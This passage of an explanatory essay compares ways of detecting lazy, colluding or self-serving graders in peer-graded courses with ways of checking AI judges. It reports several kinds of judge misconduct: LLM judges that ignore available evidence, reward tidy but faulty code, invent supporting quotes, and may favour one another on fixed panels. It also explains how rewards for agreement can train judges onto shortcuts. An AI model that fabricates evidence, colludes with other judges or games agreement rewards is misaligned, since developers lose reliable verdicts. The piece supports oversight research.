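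Two larger judges picked no winners in 102 pairs of identical, non-blank answers. But when the answers differed and the judges had the stricter of two sets of instructions, they chose the answer labelled as better in only 59% and 79% of pairs, with ties counted as failures. A judge that always declared a tie would get a perfect result on identical pairs. Null inputs can expose a judge that gives verdicts with no basis, but a judge can pass them and still miss a serious fault in a relevant answer.

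### Judges that have the evidence but don't use it

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges notice that an answer cites an outdated document. It used 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The judge received an answer citing the old standard, with the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. In some versions, it also received a line from a record of which standards were still in force. The researchers deleted half the replacements from this record, so it wrongly listed 24 of the old standards as current. The table shows how many of these 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

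| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges could evidently find the faults, since they had done so without the record, but with it they mostly passed the answer without comment. Relying on an official record is often reasonable, and Shah and colleagues can't say why the judges did it, but as a result the judges added little to what a simple lookup would have found. When warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma caught most of the faults it had missed because of the record. The warning also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

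In this test, the judges caught all or nearly all of the outdated citations when the record was correct. A developer who built anchors from those cases would wrongly conclude that the judges were checking the documents. To catch judges who don't check them, an anchor needs a fault that is visible in the documents but missing from the record.

Sound anchors don't help detect lazy graders, but they help detect graders who mark correct answers as wrong. Shah and colleagues paired each flawed answer with the same answer to a question about an earlier date, when the old standard it cited was still in force. In a pilot, one model flagged almost every old citation whatever the date, so it would have done very well on flawed anchors alone.

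A judge can also ignore the answer key. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that judges became much less reliable at grading against the reference, because they relied on what they had learned in training. Common changes to the instructions did not fix this. Ignoring the key may be welcome when the key is wrong, but the same judge will also overrule a correct key whenever it has learned something false. Ordinary anchors can't detect this behavior because their keys agree with what the judge learned in training.

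### Whether judges look at images

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) call the AI judges they tested "nearly blind to images". They gave six models a question about an image and two answers, with and without the image, and compared the models' choices with people's. Without the image, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66.45% to 65.46%, and no model's accuracy changed by more than three percentage points on that benchmark.

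This failure was hard to detect on the benchmark because people preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs. A judge could choose correctly in those pairs without looking at the image, much as a student who gives every program full marks grades a working one correctly. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 points lower when the more informative answer was wrong. The models often answered the question correctly when asked directly, so they could see what was in the image. Pairs in which the more informative answer is wrong are effective flawed anchors, and developers should report results on them separately.

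Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, argue that some tests make judges seem to use images less than they do. They gave nine judges two tests. In the edit test, each judge graded an explanation with a false claim about an image, then graded it again after the researchers altered the image to make the claim true. A judge that didn't change its verdict might have ignored the image or failed to notice the alteration. In the detection test, the image stayed the same, and each judge scored a correct explanation and a version with one false claim about the image. A judge that couldn't see the image should score the correct version higher no more than half the time.

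The judges beat this rate in 27 of 36 combinations of judge and dataset, so in most cases they were using the image. The tests disagreed most clearly on Llama-3.2-Vision, which detected every false claim on 22 science questions but never changed its verdict after an edit. Anyone who relied on the edit test would have rejected it as blind. Gemini-3.5-Flash, the newest judge in the study, did best overall on both tests and detected 87% of the false claims on average.

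Blank images can also mislead in the other direction, by making a judge seem more attentive to an image's content than it is. The four commercial judges changed their verdict 77% of the time when the image was blank, but only 57% of the time when the researchers replaced it with an unrelated one, so they were reacting partly to whether there was an image at all. The detection test in effect pairs a flawed anchor item with a matching sound one, and it uses the kind of unaltered image that the judge will see in real work.

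These results are compatible with those of Zou and colleagues. A judge may use the image well enough to spot a false claim and still prefer an informative wrong answer when choosing between two answers.

### Planted faults and real ones

Dev and colleagues edited 16 transcripts of AI agents from a benchmark on harmful requests, with much human revision, so that the agent's conduct broke the rubric. Three judges caught 14 of the 16 violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. In a companion test, with transcripts edited to satisfy the rubric, Claude Opus 4.5 judged 15 of 16 correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly failed four.

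Each of these judges caught at least some faults, so none was passing everything without looking, as the lazy Rice students did. For a single judge that grades thousands of items, it is more useful to know how often it misses each kind of fault. Sixteen anchors are too few to measure this precisely. A judge that misses 5 of 16 could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 11% to 59%. With 100 anchors and the same proportion missed, the range would be about 22% to 41%. A student would never grade 100 anchors, but an AI judge can do so easily, and most of the work is in preparing good faults.

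Faults in real work can be harder to see than planted ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an AI judge that rated software from 1 to 5. One program kept reserving memory without releasing it, so it would eventually crash under a steady load. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while a human expert gave it 1. Another program kept listening for events after the part of the screen that needed them had closed, which also wasted memory. The judge gave it 4 overall, and the expert gave it 2. Both times, the judge seems to have rewarded tidy code without working out what would happen when it ran. An anchor with a similar memory fault would catch this, especially if paired with a version that differed only in releasing the memory.

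A flawed anchor would also catch Wahi's third case, in which a code library contained passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge again gave it 4 and approvingly described the error handling as defensive. Wahi points out that the judge had examined the relevant code and misjudged it. A lazy judge might have given the same score, so a developer also needs to read the judge's reasons to find the right explanation.

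The reasons graders give need checking too. Yang et al. (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, required judges to quote evidence from an agent's transcript whenever they concluded that an attack had succeeded. In early runs, one judge invented the quotes for most of the successes it reported. A program can catch this without a trusted grade by searching the transcript for each quote. A log of the judge's actions can also show whether it ran the code or opened the source it was told to check. A genuine quote or an opened file doesn't prove that the score depended on it, so the log works best alongside anchors whose faults lie in the material the judge opened.

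## Finding colluding students from the pattern of their grades

Hamer, Ma and Kwong (2005) described an early consensus check, which needs no staff grades, in *A Method of Automatic Grade Calibration in Peer Assessment*. They expected every large class to contain some "rogue" reviewers who grade arbitrarily, and wanted to limit the damage and reward careful reviewing. Their method repeats three steps.

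1. Average the grades for each essay, counting each reviewer's grade in proportion to the reviewer's weight. All weights start equal.
2. Measure how far each reviewer is from these averages, by squaring the differences and taking their mean.
3. Give each reviewer a new weight, which is the class's average for this measure divided by the reviewer's own figure.

A reviewer whose figure is half the class average gets a weight of 2. Above 2, the weight grows only logarithmically, because otherwise one or two reviewers could decide all the grades. The results usually settle within four to six rounds.

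### Two colluders, then three

Suppose five students grade the same four essays out of 10. Ana, Ben and Cara grade honestly, with an occasional error of one point. Dan and Eve have agreed to give every essay a 10.

| Essay | Deserved grade | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dan and Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

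In the first round, Dan and Eve's mean squared difference from the averages is 6.3, while the honest students' figures are between 2.4 and 3.8. Dan and Eve therefore lose weight, which moves the averages towards the honest grades and leaves Dan and Eve further from the averages in the next round. With base-10 logarithms, the weights settle at 3.6 for Ana, 3.1 for Ben, 3.4 for Cara, and 0.4 each for Dan and Eve. The colluders' share of the total weight falls from 40% to less than 8%.

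If Cara joins the agreement and also gives everything 10, the same calculation gives Cara, Dan and Eve a weight of 3.9 each. The two honest students, Ana and Ben, get 0.5 and 0.4, so they now look like the rogues.

| Essay | Deserved grade | Two colluders: plain average | Two colluders: weighted | Three colluders: plain average | Three colluders: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8.4 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 9.8 |
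| 2 | 5 | 7.2 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 7.6 | 9.6 |

The weighting corrects most of the error when two students collude, but when three do, it makes the grades less accurate than a plain average. For example, the fourth essay deserves a 4, but the weighting raises its grade from the plain average of 7.6 to 9.6.

Hamer and colleagues tested the method on simulated classes in which up to half the reviewers were rogues, and most of the rogues still ended up with low weights. But each rogue independently chose to give top, bottom, middling or random grades, so they rarely agreed with one another. Hamer and colleagues also report that conscientious reviewers did better even when half the class used the same strategy. They acknowledge, though, that the calculation has many possible end points, and that starting from plain averages usually, but not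 always, leads to a reasonable one.

*Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015) describes a case close to the second example, in a class at a US university. The 83 students had 27 homework assignments, and each graded five submissions per assignment. The early assignments were easy, and many submissions deserved full marks. As the course went on, more students gave full marks to everything they graded, and by the 13th assignment 60% of the class did so. Students who graded diligently got low marks for their reviewing because they disagreed with the consensus. De Alfaro and colleagues report that honest students joined in, partly to save work and partly to avoid this penalty. The instructor then announced a procedure to penalise the behaviour, which became much less common for one assignment but returned when the procedure turned out not to work.

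### Song's search for colluders

In the North Carolina State University dissertation *Data Sharing in Peer-Assessment Systems for Education*, Song (2017) looked for collusion in 45,991 reviews from 309 college assignments. Students rated the work in 168 assignments and ranked it in the other 141. Reviewers and authors were always anonymous to each other.

Song treated each assignment as a network, with an arrow from each reviewer to each student reviewed, and counted a review as favourable if its score was higher than 80% of the scores in that assignment. The algorithms searched for two patterns:

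- **Pervasive collusion** means giving high scores to everyone. The program flagged students who had done more reviews than average and had made more than 95% of them favourable.
- **Small-circle collusion** means exchanging high scores within a group. The program looked for closed loops of up to four students in which every review was favourable. Each member's average score from inside the loop also had to be at least 5% higher than the average from outside, so that the program would not flag a few strong students who happened to review each other.

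| | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reviews by pervasive colluders | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Share of reviews within small circles | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Average inflation, out of 100 points | 1.42 | 1.03 |

The zero for ranking follows almost automatically from the definition, because a student who ranks four pieces of work can't put them all near the top. This is an advantage of ranking, but it doesn't show that the students who ranked were more honest or worked harder.

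To measure inflation, Song deleted the suspects' reviews and recalculated each assignment's average score. The change was less than a point in more than half the assignments, and between 5 and 10 points in the worst cases. This method probably overstates the effect of collusion. The program flags reviewers as suspects partly because they gave high scores, so deleting their reviews would lower the average even if they had all been honest.

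Nobody checked whether the suspects had colluded. The data were anonymous, and Song calls the students only suspects. Those who gave everyone high scores may have been lazy rather than colluding. In another system, where a teacher did check, most of the flags were false alarms. The program in *A Hybrid Approach for Mitigating Learners’ Rogue Review Behavior in Peer Assessment* (Badea and Popescu, 2022) flagged 172 of 707 reviews for signs such as very fast submission, identical grades or copied comments. The teacher judged only 39 of the 172 to be rogue. The teacher confirmed 27 of the 47 reviews with the most or the strongest signs.

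Song also found that leniency may spread. In the ten assignments with the most widespread collusion, students whom the program had not flagged gave an average score of 95, compared with 85 across all assignments. Song suggests peer pressure as the cause. Easy assignments would produce the same pattern, because all students would have good reason to give high scores. Small circles had no such effect.

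Song's data generally do not show the growth in collusion that de Alfaro and colleagues saw during a semester. Inflation hardly changed over time, although in one course it rose from nothing on the first assignment to 5.7 points on the third.

These patterns affect reputation systems, which weight reviewers by agreement much as Hamer's method does. A student who overrates a friend will usually disagree with the friend's other reviewers, so the student's reviews will count for less. Reviews by students who give everyone high scores also count for less while those students are a minority. But in four of Song's assignments, such students wrote more than half of the reviews, so a reputation system would have rewarded them and penalised the honest students.

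### Why anchors miss a favour for a friend

Flawed anchors catch students who give everyone full marks, even when most students do it, but they miss a student who inflates only a friend's grade and grades the anchors honestly. Training doesn't help either, since the student already knows how to grade properly.

Anchors can increase the effect of a friend's inflated grade. Suppose four honest students give an essay 60 and the author's friend gives it 80. The average is 64. If the friend has graded every anchor accurately and the course doubles the friend's weight as a result, the average rises to 66.7. The median would stay at 60, which is a good reason to use it. An anchor would reveal the favouritism only if the grader believed a friend had written it.

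To tell whether a suspicious grade was a favour, the course has to compare it with the grades other students gave the same essay, or have staff regrade the essay.

### What random assignment buys

A simpler protection is to make it unlikely that friends grade each other at all. About three quarters of the peer-grading systems that Paul and colleagues reviewed assign work at random. In a class of 1,000 where each student grades five others, the chance that one particular student grades another is 5/999, or about 0.5%. The chance that two friends grade each other is the square of this, roughly 1 in 40,000. The class contains 499,500 possible pairs, so the expected number of pairs who grade each other is

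499,500 × (5/999)² ≈ 12.5.

Only 12 or 13 pairs in the whole class could exchange favours by grading each other, and most of them will be strangers. A ring of ten friends who have all agreed to help one another will also have few chances to do so. On average, only 0.45 of their 50 gradings per assignment will be of another member's work.

If everyone grades five others, an average of about 12.5 pairs of students will grade each other, whatever the class size. A small class has far fewer possible pairs, so any two students are more likely to grade each other. With 50 students, two friends have about a 1 in 96 chance of doing so on each assignment, so it may well happen over a semester.

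Chance also complicates the search for small circles. If 47 students each rank four pieces of work, which is close to the average for Song's ranking assignments, distributing the work at random produces about 8 mutual pairs, 21 loops of three students and 61 loops of four. If a first place counts as a favourable review, a quarter of all reviews are favourable. About one loop per assignment will then consist entirely of favourable reviews by luck, and such loops will contain about 1.6% of the reviews. Song found 3.4% of reviews in small circles. The comparison with scores from outside the loop would remove some of the lucky loops, but coincidence could still explain a good part of that figure.

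Random assignment doesn't stop students who give everybody top marks, since they don't care whose work they grade. Students can also get round it by telling friends how to recognise their work.

### Teammates who rate each other

Raters can't be assigned at random when students rate their teammates' contributions to a group project, because everyone in the group has to rate everyone else. *Assessing the impact of peer-evaluation on assessed group work* (Guest and Riegler, 2023) studied 179 economics students in 31 groups. Each student divided 100 points among the other members of the group, and these points affected individual marks.

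Guest and Riegler began with pairs who had each given the other more than an equal share of points. They call this mutual high scoring, and found it in 69 of 411 pairs. Two hard-working students might deserve such scores, so they then compared each score with what the rest of the group had given the same person. In their example of a five-person group, Jon and Robert give each other 34 points and everyone else 22. The other three members give Jon an average of 25 and Robert 26.7. Robert's score for Jon is therefore 9 points above the others' average, and Jon's score for Robert is 7.3 points above it.

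The share of pairs counted as suspicious falls as the excess required of both students rises. It was 9.0% with a threshold of one point, 7.3% with two and 4.1% with three. Riegler and Guest (2025), in *Does widespread collusion undermine the case for using peer-assessment schemes*, put potential collusion at 4–7% of pairs but found at least one such pair in 35–55% of groups. The share of groups is higher because each group contains many pairs (15 in a group of six), so even a low rate of suspicious pairs will affect many groups. Two students may also show the excess without colluding, because they worked closely together and know more about each other's contribution than their teammates do.

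### Graders who help themselves

When a course grades on a curve, a student acting alone can also gain by marking down rivals. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) introduces a test for this in courses where students rank one another's work.

For each student, the test compares how well the student's own work does given the ranking they submitted with how well it would do on average if they had ranked at random. It adds up these gains over the class, then repeatedly shuffles the list of who wrote what and recalculates the total. An honest student's ranking doesn't depend on which work is their own, so shuffling the authors should make little difference. If the real total is more favourable than about 95% of the shuffled ones, the test flags the class as having some students who are manipulating their rankings. This reasoning requires work to be assigned to students at random,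 because otherwise the work a student receives might depend on what that student wrote.

Fifty-five students at Carnegie Mellon University played a ranking game in which they were told to manipulate. They played the first four rounds against honest bots and the fifth against each other. The table shows how often the test detected the manipulation, with a 5% false-alarm rate. One version of the test also used impartial rankings, which in this experiment were the true rankings.

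| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With impartial rankings | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
| Without | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

Detection improved over the first four rounds because the students got better at cheating. In the first round, half of them reversed the true order, which gains nothing on average. The test detects only manipulation that works. By the fourth round, nearly all had learned to put their closest rivals last. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the poor result in round 5 to an unlucky assignment of students, and the test did better in simulations with many assignments. Without impartial rankings, the test was close to useless on a single round, although evidence could accumulate over several runs of a course.

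The test gives one result for the whole class, so an instructor can learn from it that manipulation is occurring but not who is responsible. It is also designed to detect students who help their own work, not rings of colluding students.

### Removing a suspected group

Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, look for rings at scientific conferences, where authors review one another's papers. They borrow an idea from Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auctions, which measure a bidder's influence by working out what would have happened without that bidder. Here the calculation removes all the reviews written by a suspected group. Three tests then ask different questions:

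- **Promotion:** Do the group's own papers lose places among the accepted papers when its reviews disappear?
- **Suppression:** Do other people's papers get higher average scores?
- **Variance:** Do reviewers disagree unusually strongly about the group's papers? This test uses all the reviews.

Each test compares the suspected group's result with those of 200 random groups of the same size and flags it if fewer than about 1% of the random groups have results as extreme.

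Real collusion rings are secret, so Rabinovitz and colleagues added simulated ones to two sets of real review scores. The larger set covered 2,594 papers from the 2021 machine-learning conference ICLR, and the smaller covered 172 submissions. The researchers made members of a ring 2.5 times as likely as chance to review each other's papers, and tested seven kinds of collusion and an honest control.

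| Type of collusion | What the ring does | Tests that missed it or struggled |
|---|---|---|
| Full coordination | Scores its own papers high and rivals' low | Variance, on the smaller dataset |
| Promotion only | Scores its own papers high | Suppression; variance, on the smaller dataset |
| Suppression only | Scores rivals' papers low | Variance; promotion, on the smaller dataset |
| Mild bias (two types) | Shifts scores by 10% or 20% of the maximum | Variance; promotion, on the smaller dataset |
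| Occasional collusion | Coordinates fully about half the time | Variance |
| Borderline papers only | Changes scores only near the acceptance threshold | Variance |

Rabinovitz and colleagues designed the variance test to catch subtle strategies that the other two tests might miss, but it caught only the two most overt strategies, and only in rings of 80 or more on the larger dataset. It detected nothing on the smaller dataset, where members of a large ring soon wrote most of the reviews of one another's papers, leaving few honest reviews to disagree with theirs.

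Combining the tests worked much better, reliably detecting most types of ring with about 20 members at ICLR and about 25 in the smaller dataset, while each test's false-positive rate stayed below 1%. These rings are still large, so the method isn't suited to the pairs in Guest and Riegler's study or to Song's circles of up to four. It also fails when a ring reaches about half of the reviewers, for the same reason that Hamer's weighting fails in the example with three colluders.

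Conference organisers won't usually have a suspected group in mind, so Rabinovitz and colleagues also built a search that starts from reviewers with similar research interests and institutions. It can produce a broad or a narrow list of suspects. For larger rings, the broad list included about 80% of the members, but only 55% of the people on it were guilty. More than 90% of the people on the narrow list were guilty, but it included only about 20% of the ring. These figures are for rings that used the most blatant strategy and whose members had similar interests, as the search assumes.

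### A panel that always meets

Panels of AI judges usually lack the protection of random assignment. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), each model ranks the anonymised answers of all the models, including its own, on every question. Five models form ten pairs, and the two models in each pair would grade each other on every question. A thousand questions would create 10,000 opportunities to exchange favours, compared with 12 or 13 in the class of 1,000 students.

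A fixed panel is risky even if its members don't grade one another. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used the same three models throughout to vote on whether reviews had found errors planted in scientific papers, so any two of them could decide every vote. Their votes correlated at 0.90 to 0.93, but this isn't a sign of collusion, because the models had a record of the planted errors to check against. On a task without such a record, the correlations in a similar panel were only 0.32 to 0.58.

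The VCG-inspired tests would not work on a panel this small. Five models form only ten pairs, so the single most suspicious pair is 10% of them, far above the 1% threshold. In a panel of three, two colluders are already too many for the method to work.

Developers could restore some of the protection by drawing judges at random from a larger pool. With three judges per item from a pool of ten models, any given pair would judge together on one item in 15. But a fixed panel makes favouritism easier to detect, because one model may grade another thousands of times, enough to measure even a small, steady favour, while a student may grade a friend only once in a course. To measure it, developers would need trusted grades or judges from outside the pair, and a comparison with other models' answers of the same quality, because models can also overrate each other's answers simply by sharing blind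 spots.

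## Spot checks compared with rewards for agreement

### A class that checked its graders

About 70 students in a course on computers and society at the University of British Columbia each had to write a short essay every week, which was more than the teaching assistants (TAs) could grade. *Mechanical TA* describes the peer-grading system that James Wright, Chris Thornton and Kevin Leyton-Brown built for the course and used in 2011, 2012 and 2013.

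Each student graded three classmates' essays, and each essay received the median grade. Students started as "supervised", which meant that a TA graded every essay they reviewed, only the TA's grade counted, and the TA also marked their reviews. Students whose reviews earned a high enough average mark became "independent". Their grades then counted, and they automatically got full marks for reviewing unless a TA checked their work.

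The TAs checked a random selection of essays, plus every essay that received 80% or more, because otherwise students could avoid the work of reviewing by giving everyone a high grade. A TA who found a poor review could go back and mark the same student's earlier reviews. Students could also appeal a grade by explaining in 100 words why it was unfair.

In 2011 promotion was easy, and many students later returned to supervision after spot checks and appeals. In 2013, when the course had a rewritten rubric and added practice essays, every student became independent and all but one remained independent. TAs gave independent students' reviews clearly higher marks than supervised students' reviews, so promotion picked out better graders. But every class had spot checks, so the study can't show how much they contributed.

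### Paying graders to agree

Peer prediction rewards raters according to how their reports relate to other raters' reports, so it doesn't need TAs. In the simplest version, a student earns points for giving the same grade as a randomly chosen classmate.

Suppose students grade essays pass or fail, and half the essays deserve a pass. A student who reads an essay gets the grade right 80% of the time, independently of other students. The effort of reading is equivalent to losing 1 point, and a student earns 10 points for matching another student's grade. If everyone reads, two students agree on 68% of essays (0.8² + 0.2²), so each earns an average of 6.8 points, or 5.8 after subtracting 1 for effort. A student who guesses while the others read earns an average of 5. Everyone reading is therefore an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

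But giving every essay a pass is also an equilibrium. The students always agree, so they earn 10 points each without reading anything. A student who started reading would match the others only half the time.

Researchers address this particular problem by subtracting the rate at which two students agree on different essays from the rate at which they agree on the same one. Students who pass every essay have equal rates, so they earn nothing. Students who read the essays agree on 68% of shared essays and 50% of different ones. They earn 1.8 points, or 0.8 after subtracting 1 point for the effort of reading, so reading is now the better strategy.

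### A shortcut that everyone can see

This remedy works if each student has only one piece of information about an essay, but Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this assumption is unrealistic. A student can also see at a glance how long the essay is. Suppose that half the essays are long, that length is unrelated to quality, and that everyone passes the long essays and fails the short ones. The students then always agree on the same essay and agree half the time on different ones, so they earn 5 points each, far more than students who actually read the essays.

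The general argument has four steps.

1. Each rater can observe a costly signal that is informative about quality, and a free one that is not. In the simplest case, the free signal is unrelated to quality and identical for all raters.
2. The scheme sees only the raters' reports. It is "universal", which means that it works without advance knowledge of how the signals are distributed and for any group of three or more raters.
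3. Take two signals that raters could report in equilibrium, and suppose that one of them pays every rater at least as much as the other. The better-paying signal could be the free one, and the scheme has no way of knowing. No universal scheme can therefore guarantee that honest reporting is the best equilibrium for the raters.
4. Now suppose that both signals have the same distribution. They earn the same reward, but the free one saves the cost of reading, so every rater prefers the equilibrium in which nobody reads.

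The last two steps show that such settings exist for every universal scheme, but they don't show that every class is one. If careful grading produced much closer agreement than the shortcut did, honest grading could still earn the highest reward. In the experiments that Gao and colleagues review, people sometimes reported truthfully and sometimes settled on an uninformative pattern.

A scheme can distinguish the two signals if some of its grades depend on quality. Gao and colleagues' alternative rewards a student for matching a trusted grade on a random share of items and pays a flat amount for the rest. This is close to what the Vancouver course did with independent students. The table compares average earnings per essay in the example, after subtracting the cost of reading. The figures exclude the flat payment, which is the same whatever the student does, and are based on the assumption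 that staff grades are always right.

| What earns the reward | Everyone reads | Everyone passes everything | Everyone goes by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a classmate | 5.8 | 10 | 10 |
| The same, minus agreement on different essays | 0.8 | 0 | 5 |
| Matching the staff, who check half the essays | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

### How many items to check

Reading raises a student's chance of matching the staff from 0.5 to 0.8. If the staff check a share *p* of the essays, reading pays when

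10 × 0.8 × *p* − 1 > 10 × 0.5 × *p*,

which means that *p* must be more than one third. In general, the share must exceed

cost of effort / (reward for a match × improvement in the chance of a match).

This formula doesn't include classmates' behaviour, so above the threshold reading is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do. With peer prediction, reading is guaranteed to be best only if the others read too.

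Gao and colleagues prove that a course usually needs more staff checks if it also rewards agreement on the unchecked essays. Suppose that students in the example earn the corrected reward for agreement on those essays. Students who all go by length earn 5 points on average, however many essays the staff check. Students who all read earn 8*p* + 1.8(1 − *p*) − 1, which doesn't reach 5 until *p* is about 68%. The combined scheme needs at least twice as many trusted grades as spot checks alone because the checks have to outweigh the reward for agreeing about length.

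The theorem has a condition. Consider the equilibrium in which raters make no effort and use whichever shortcut does best against the trusted grades. With free effort and no spot checks, this equilibrium must exist and must pay every rater at least as well as honest grading, and some rater better. If so, the combined scheme never needs fewer checks than the simple one to make honesty the best equilibrium, whatever effort costs. Gao and colleagues show that all the universal schemes they knew of meet the condition, given a free signal that is evenly spread over the possible grades and a particular formula for the spot-check reward. (For schemes that also ask raters to predict others' reports, they add a condition on how the scheme scores the predictions.)

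The simple scheme also assumes that the trusted grades are unbiased, though they may be noisy, and that a student who knew a check was coming would find it worthwhile to read the essay. If length predicted the staff's grade 70% of the time, reading would raise the chance of a match by only 0.1, and even checking every essay would give students just enough expected reward to make up for the effort of reading.

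The same problem arises when most work is good. If 80% of essays deserve a pass, a student who gives every essay a pass matches the staff as often as one who reads them. Subtracting agreement on different essays helps here too, if students' grades are compared with staff grades. Passing every essay then earns nothing, while a reader earns 1.92 points for each checked essay, so reading is worthwhile once the staff check 52% of the essays. The Vancouver course handled the problem by checking all high grades, which lazy students tend to give.

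Checking a third of all essays would still be a lot of work in a MOOC. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2017) points out that with a fixed reward, the work also grows in proportion to the number of raters. A course can check fewer essays if each check carries a larger reward or penalty. If a match earned 100 points instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 3.3%. Marking a student's earlier reviews after finding a bad one also raises the stakes of each check.

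De Alfaro and colleagues propose a hierarchy instead. Staff check the grading of only the students at the top level. Each of these students shares an assignment with the students below them, and the same arrangement repeats at each lower level. Students lose points for disagreeing with the level above. Staff do the same amount of work however large the class is, and honest grading is the only equilibrium, provided that students know their level in advance and enough of them are capable graders.

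### Checking some grades more often than others

Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, reduced the staff's work by letting the chance of a check depend on the reported grade. Their model has two possible grades, and students earn a reward only when a TA checks them and agrees. In the best scheme, the chance of a check depends only on the grade the student reported, not on what other students reported.

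For example, suppose that 70% of essays deserve a pass, students and TAs are each right 90% of the time, and a student loses 1 point for the effort of reading and earns 10 for matching the TA's grade. With a single rate for all grades, the TAs would have to check 62.5% of students' grades. Solving the model's conditions with separate rates gives 25% for passes and 49% for fails. At those rates, a student expects the same score from grading honestly as from always saying "pass" or always saying "fail" without reading, so slightly higher rates make honesty best.

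The scheme checks the rarer grade more often because each check gives a student a chance to earn a reward. A lazy student will usually say "pass", so checking passes less often gives that student fewer chances to earn. In the Vancouver course, by contrast, a check could only lower an independent student's marks, so it made sense to check high grades more often.

If three students grade each essay, the TAs would have to read about 37% of the essays in this example, compared with 62.5% at the single rate. When one student fails an essay and another passes it, the TA may grade it to check the first student but not use that grade to check the second. Using it for both would make lazy passes more rewarding, so the TAs would have to do more checks overall. For this calculation, an instructor would have to estimate how often essays pass and how often graders err.

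### Later versions of the classroom system

By 2018 the Vancouver course had about 120 students, and each essay received four or five peer grades. The TAs still graded between 474 and 644 of the roughly 1,300 essays in each of four offerings. They mostly chose essays whose peer grades were suspiciously high or strongly disagreed, or whose graders had a poor record.

Zarkoob and colleagues used these classes to test their Bayesian model, which estimates each student's effort, bias and reliability. The model assumes a student who makes no effort usually gives a grade near the class average. Including effort significantly improved the model's predictions of unseen grades in two of the four classes. The later classes did more to discourage lazy grading, which may be why including effort helped less there.

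Effort was hard to measure even in simulated classes that followed the model. After one week, the estimated ranking of students by effort correlated at only 0.3 with the true ranking, compared with 0.6 for reliability. Over the following weeks, the correlations rose to about 0.7 and 0.9. The real classes couldn't provide a test of accuracy because the TAs had mostly graded suspicious essays. This is a good way to find bad grades, but estimating how common they are requires random checks.

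*Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown, 2024) describes how the course came to use the model, which multiplies a student's estimated effort and reliability into a "dependability" score. Students stay supervised until a pessimistic estimate of this score is high enough, while a more realistic estimate determines their marks for grading. In the autumn of 2022, average dependability rose by as much as 36% during the course. Some of that rise may not be real improvement, since the model gives every student a low initial estimate and updates it as evidence arrives. Students' average rating of the fairness of their grades rose from 2.7 to 3.25 out of 5 after the model came into use.

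### What takes the place of a student's grade

If a developer trains an AI judge by reinforcement learning, the reward serves the same role as the student's grade. Training strengthens whatever behaviour produces the reward, whether or not the judge wants it or knows about it, so Gao and colleagues' argument also applies to judges trained to agree with one another. They could all earn the full reward by preferring the longer answer, even if careful judging takes no extra effort, because verdicts alone don't show whether the judges are responding to quality or length. Whether training would produce this outcome depends on how the judges behave at the start and on which habit is easier to learn.

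The arithmetic of spot checks changes more. A flat reward for unchecked items gives a judge nothing to learn from, so a developer can train only on the items that have trusted grades. There must be enough of these to learn from, but they don't have to make up a minimum share of all items. A minimum share is needed again if the developer also penalises computation. Suppose the judge loses 1 point whenever it opens a source, but earns 10 points for a correct verdict only on checked items. With the same chances of a match as before, training will favour leaving the source unopened unless more than a third of the items are checked. The developer can avoid this by penalising computation only on checked items. A course can't do the same, because reading takes up a student's time whether or not anyone checks.

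Rewards no longer affect an AI judge once its training is finished, but the developer still decides whether to keep using it. Keeping the judges that agree best with the rest of a panel favours shared habits, including shared mistakes, which are common among AI judges. Keeping those that do best on random checks against trusted grades favours accuracy. The number of checks depends only on how precisely the developer needs to know a judge's accuracy, whereas checks in a class must give every student a reason to read the work. If an AI judge is right on 80 of 100 randomly chosen items, its true accuracy is probably between 71% and 87%, whether it has judged a thousand items or a million.

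### Peer prediction with language models

Trusted grades may be unavailable when AI models do work that is too hard for people to check, so researchers have returned to peer prediction. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used it to score models' answers to questions. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely another model's answer is, before and after seeing the answer under evaluation. The score is

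log(probability after) − log(probability before),

so an answer scores well if it helps to predict what other models will say. The expert doesn't have to decide which answer is right.

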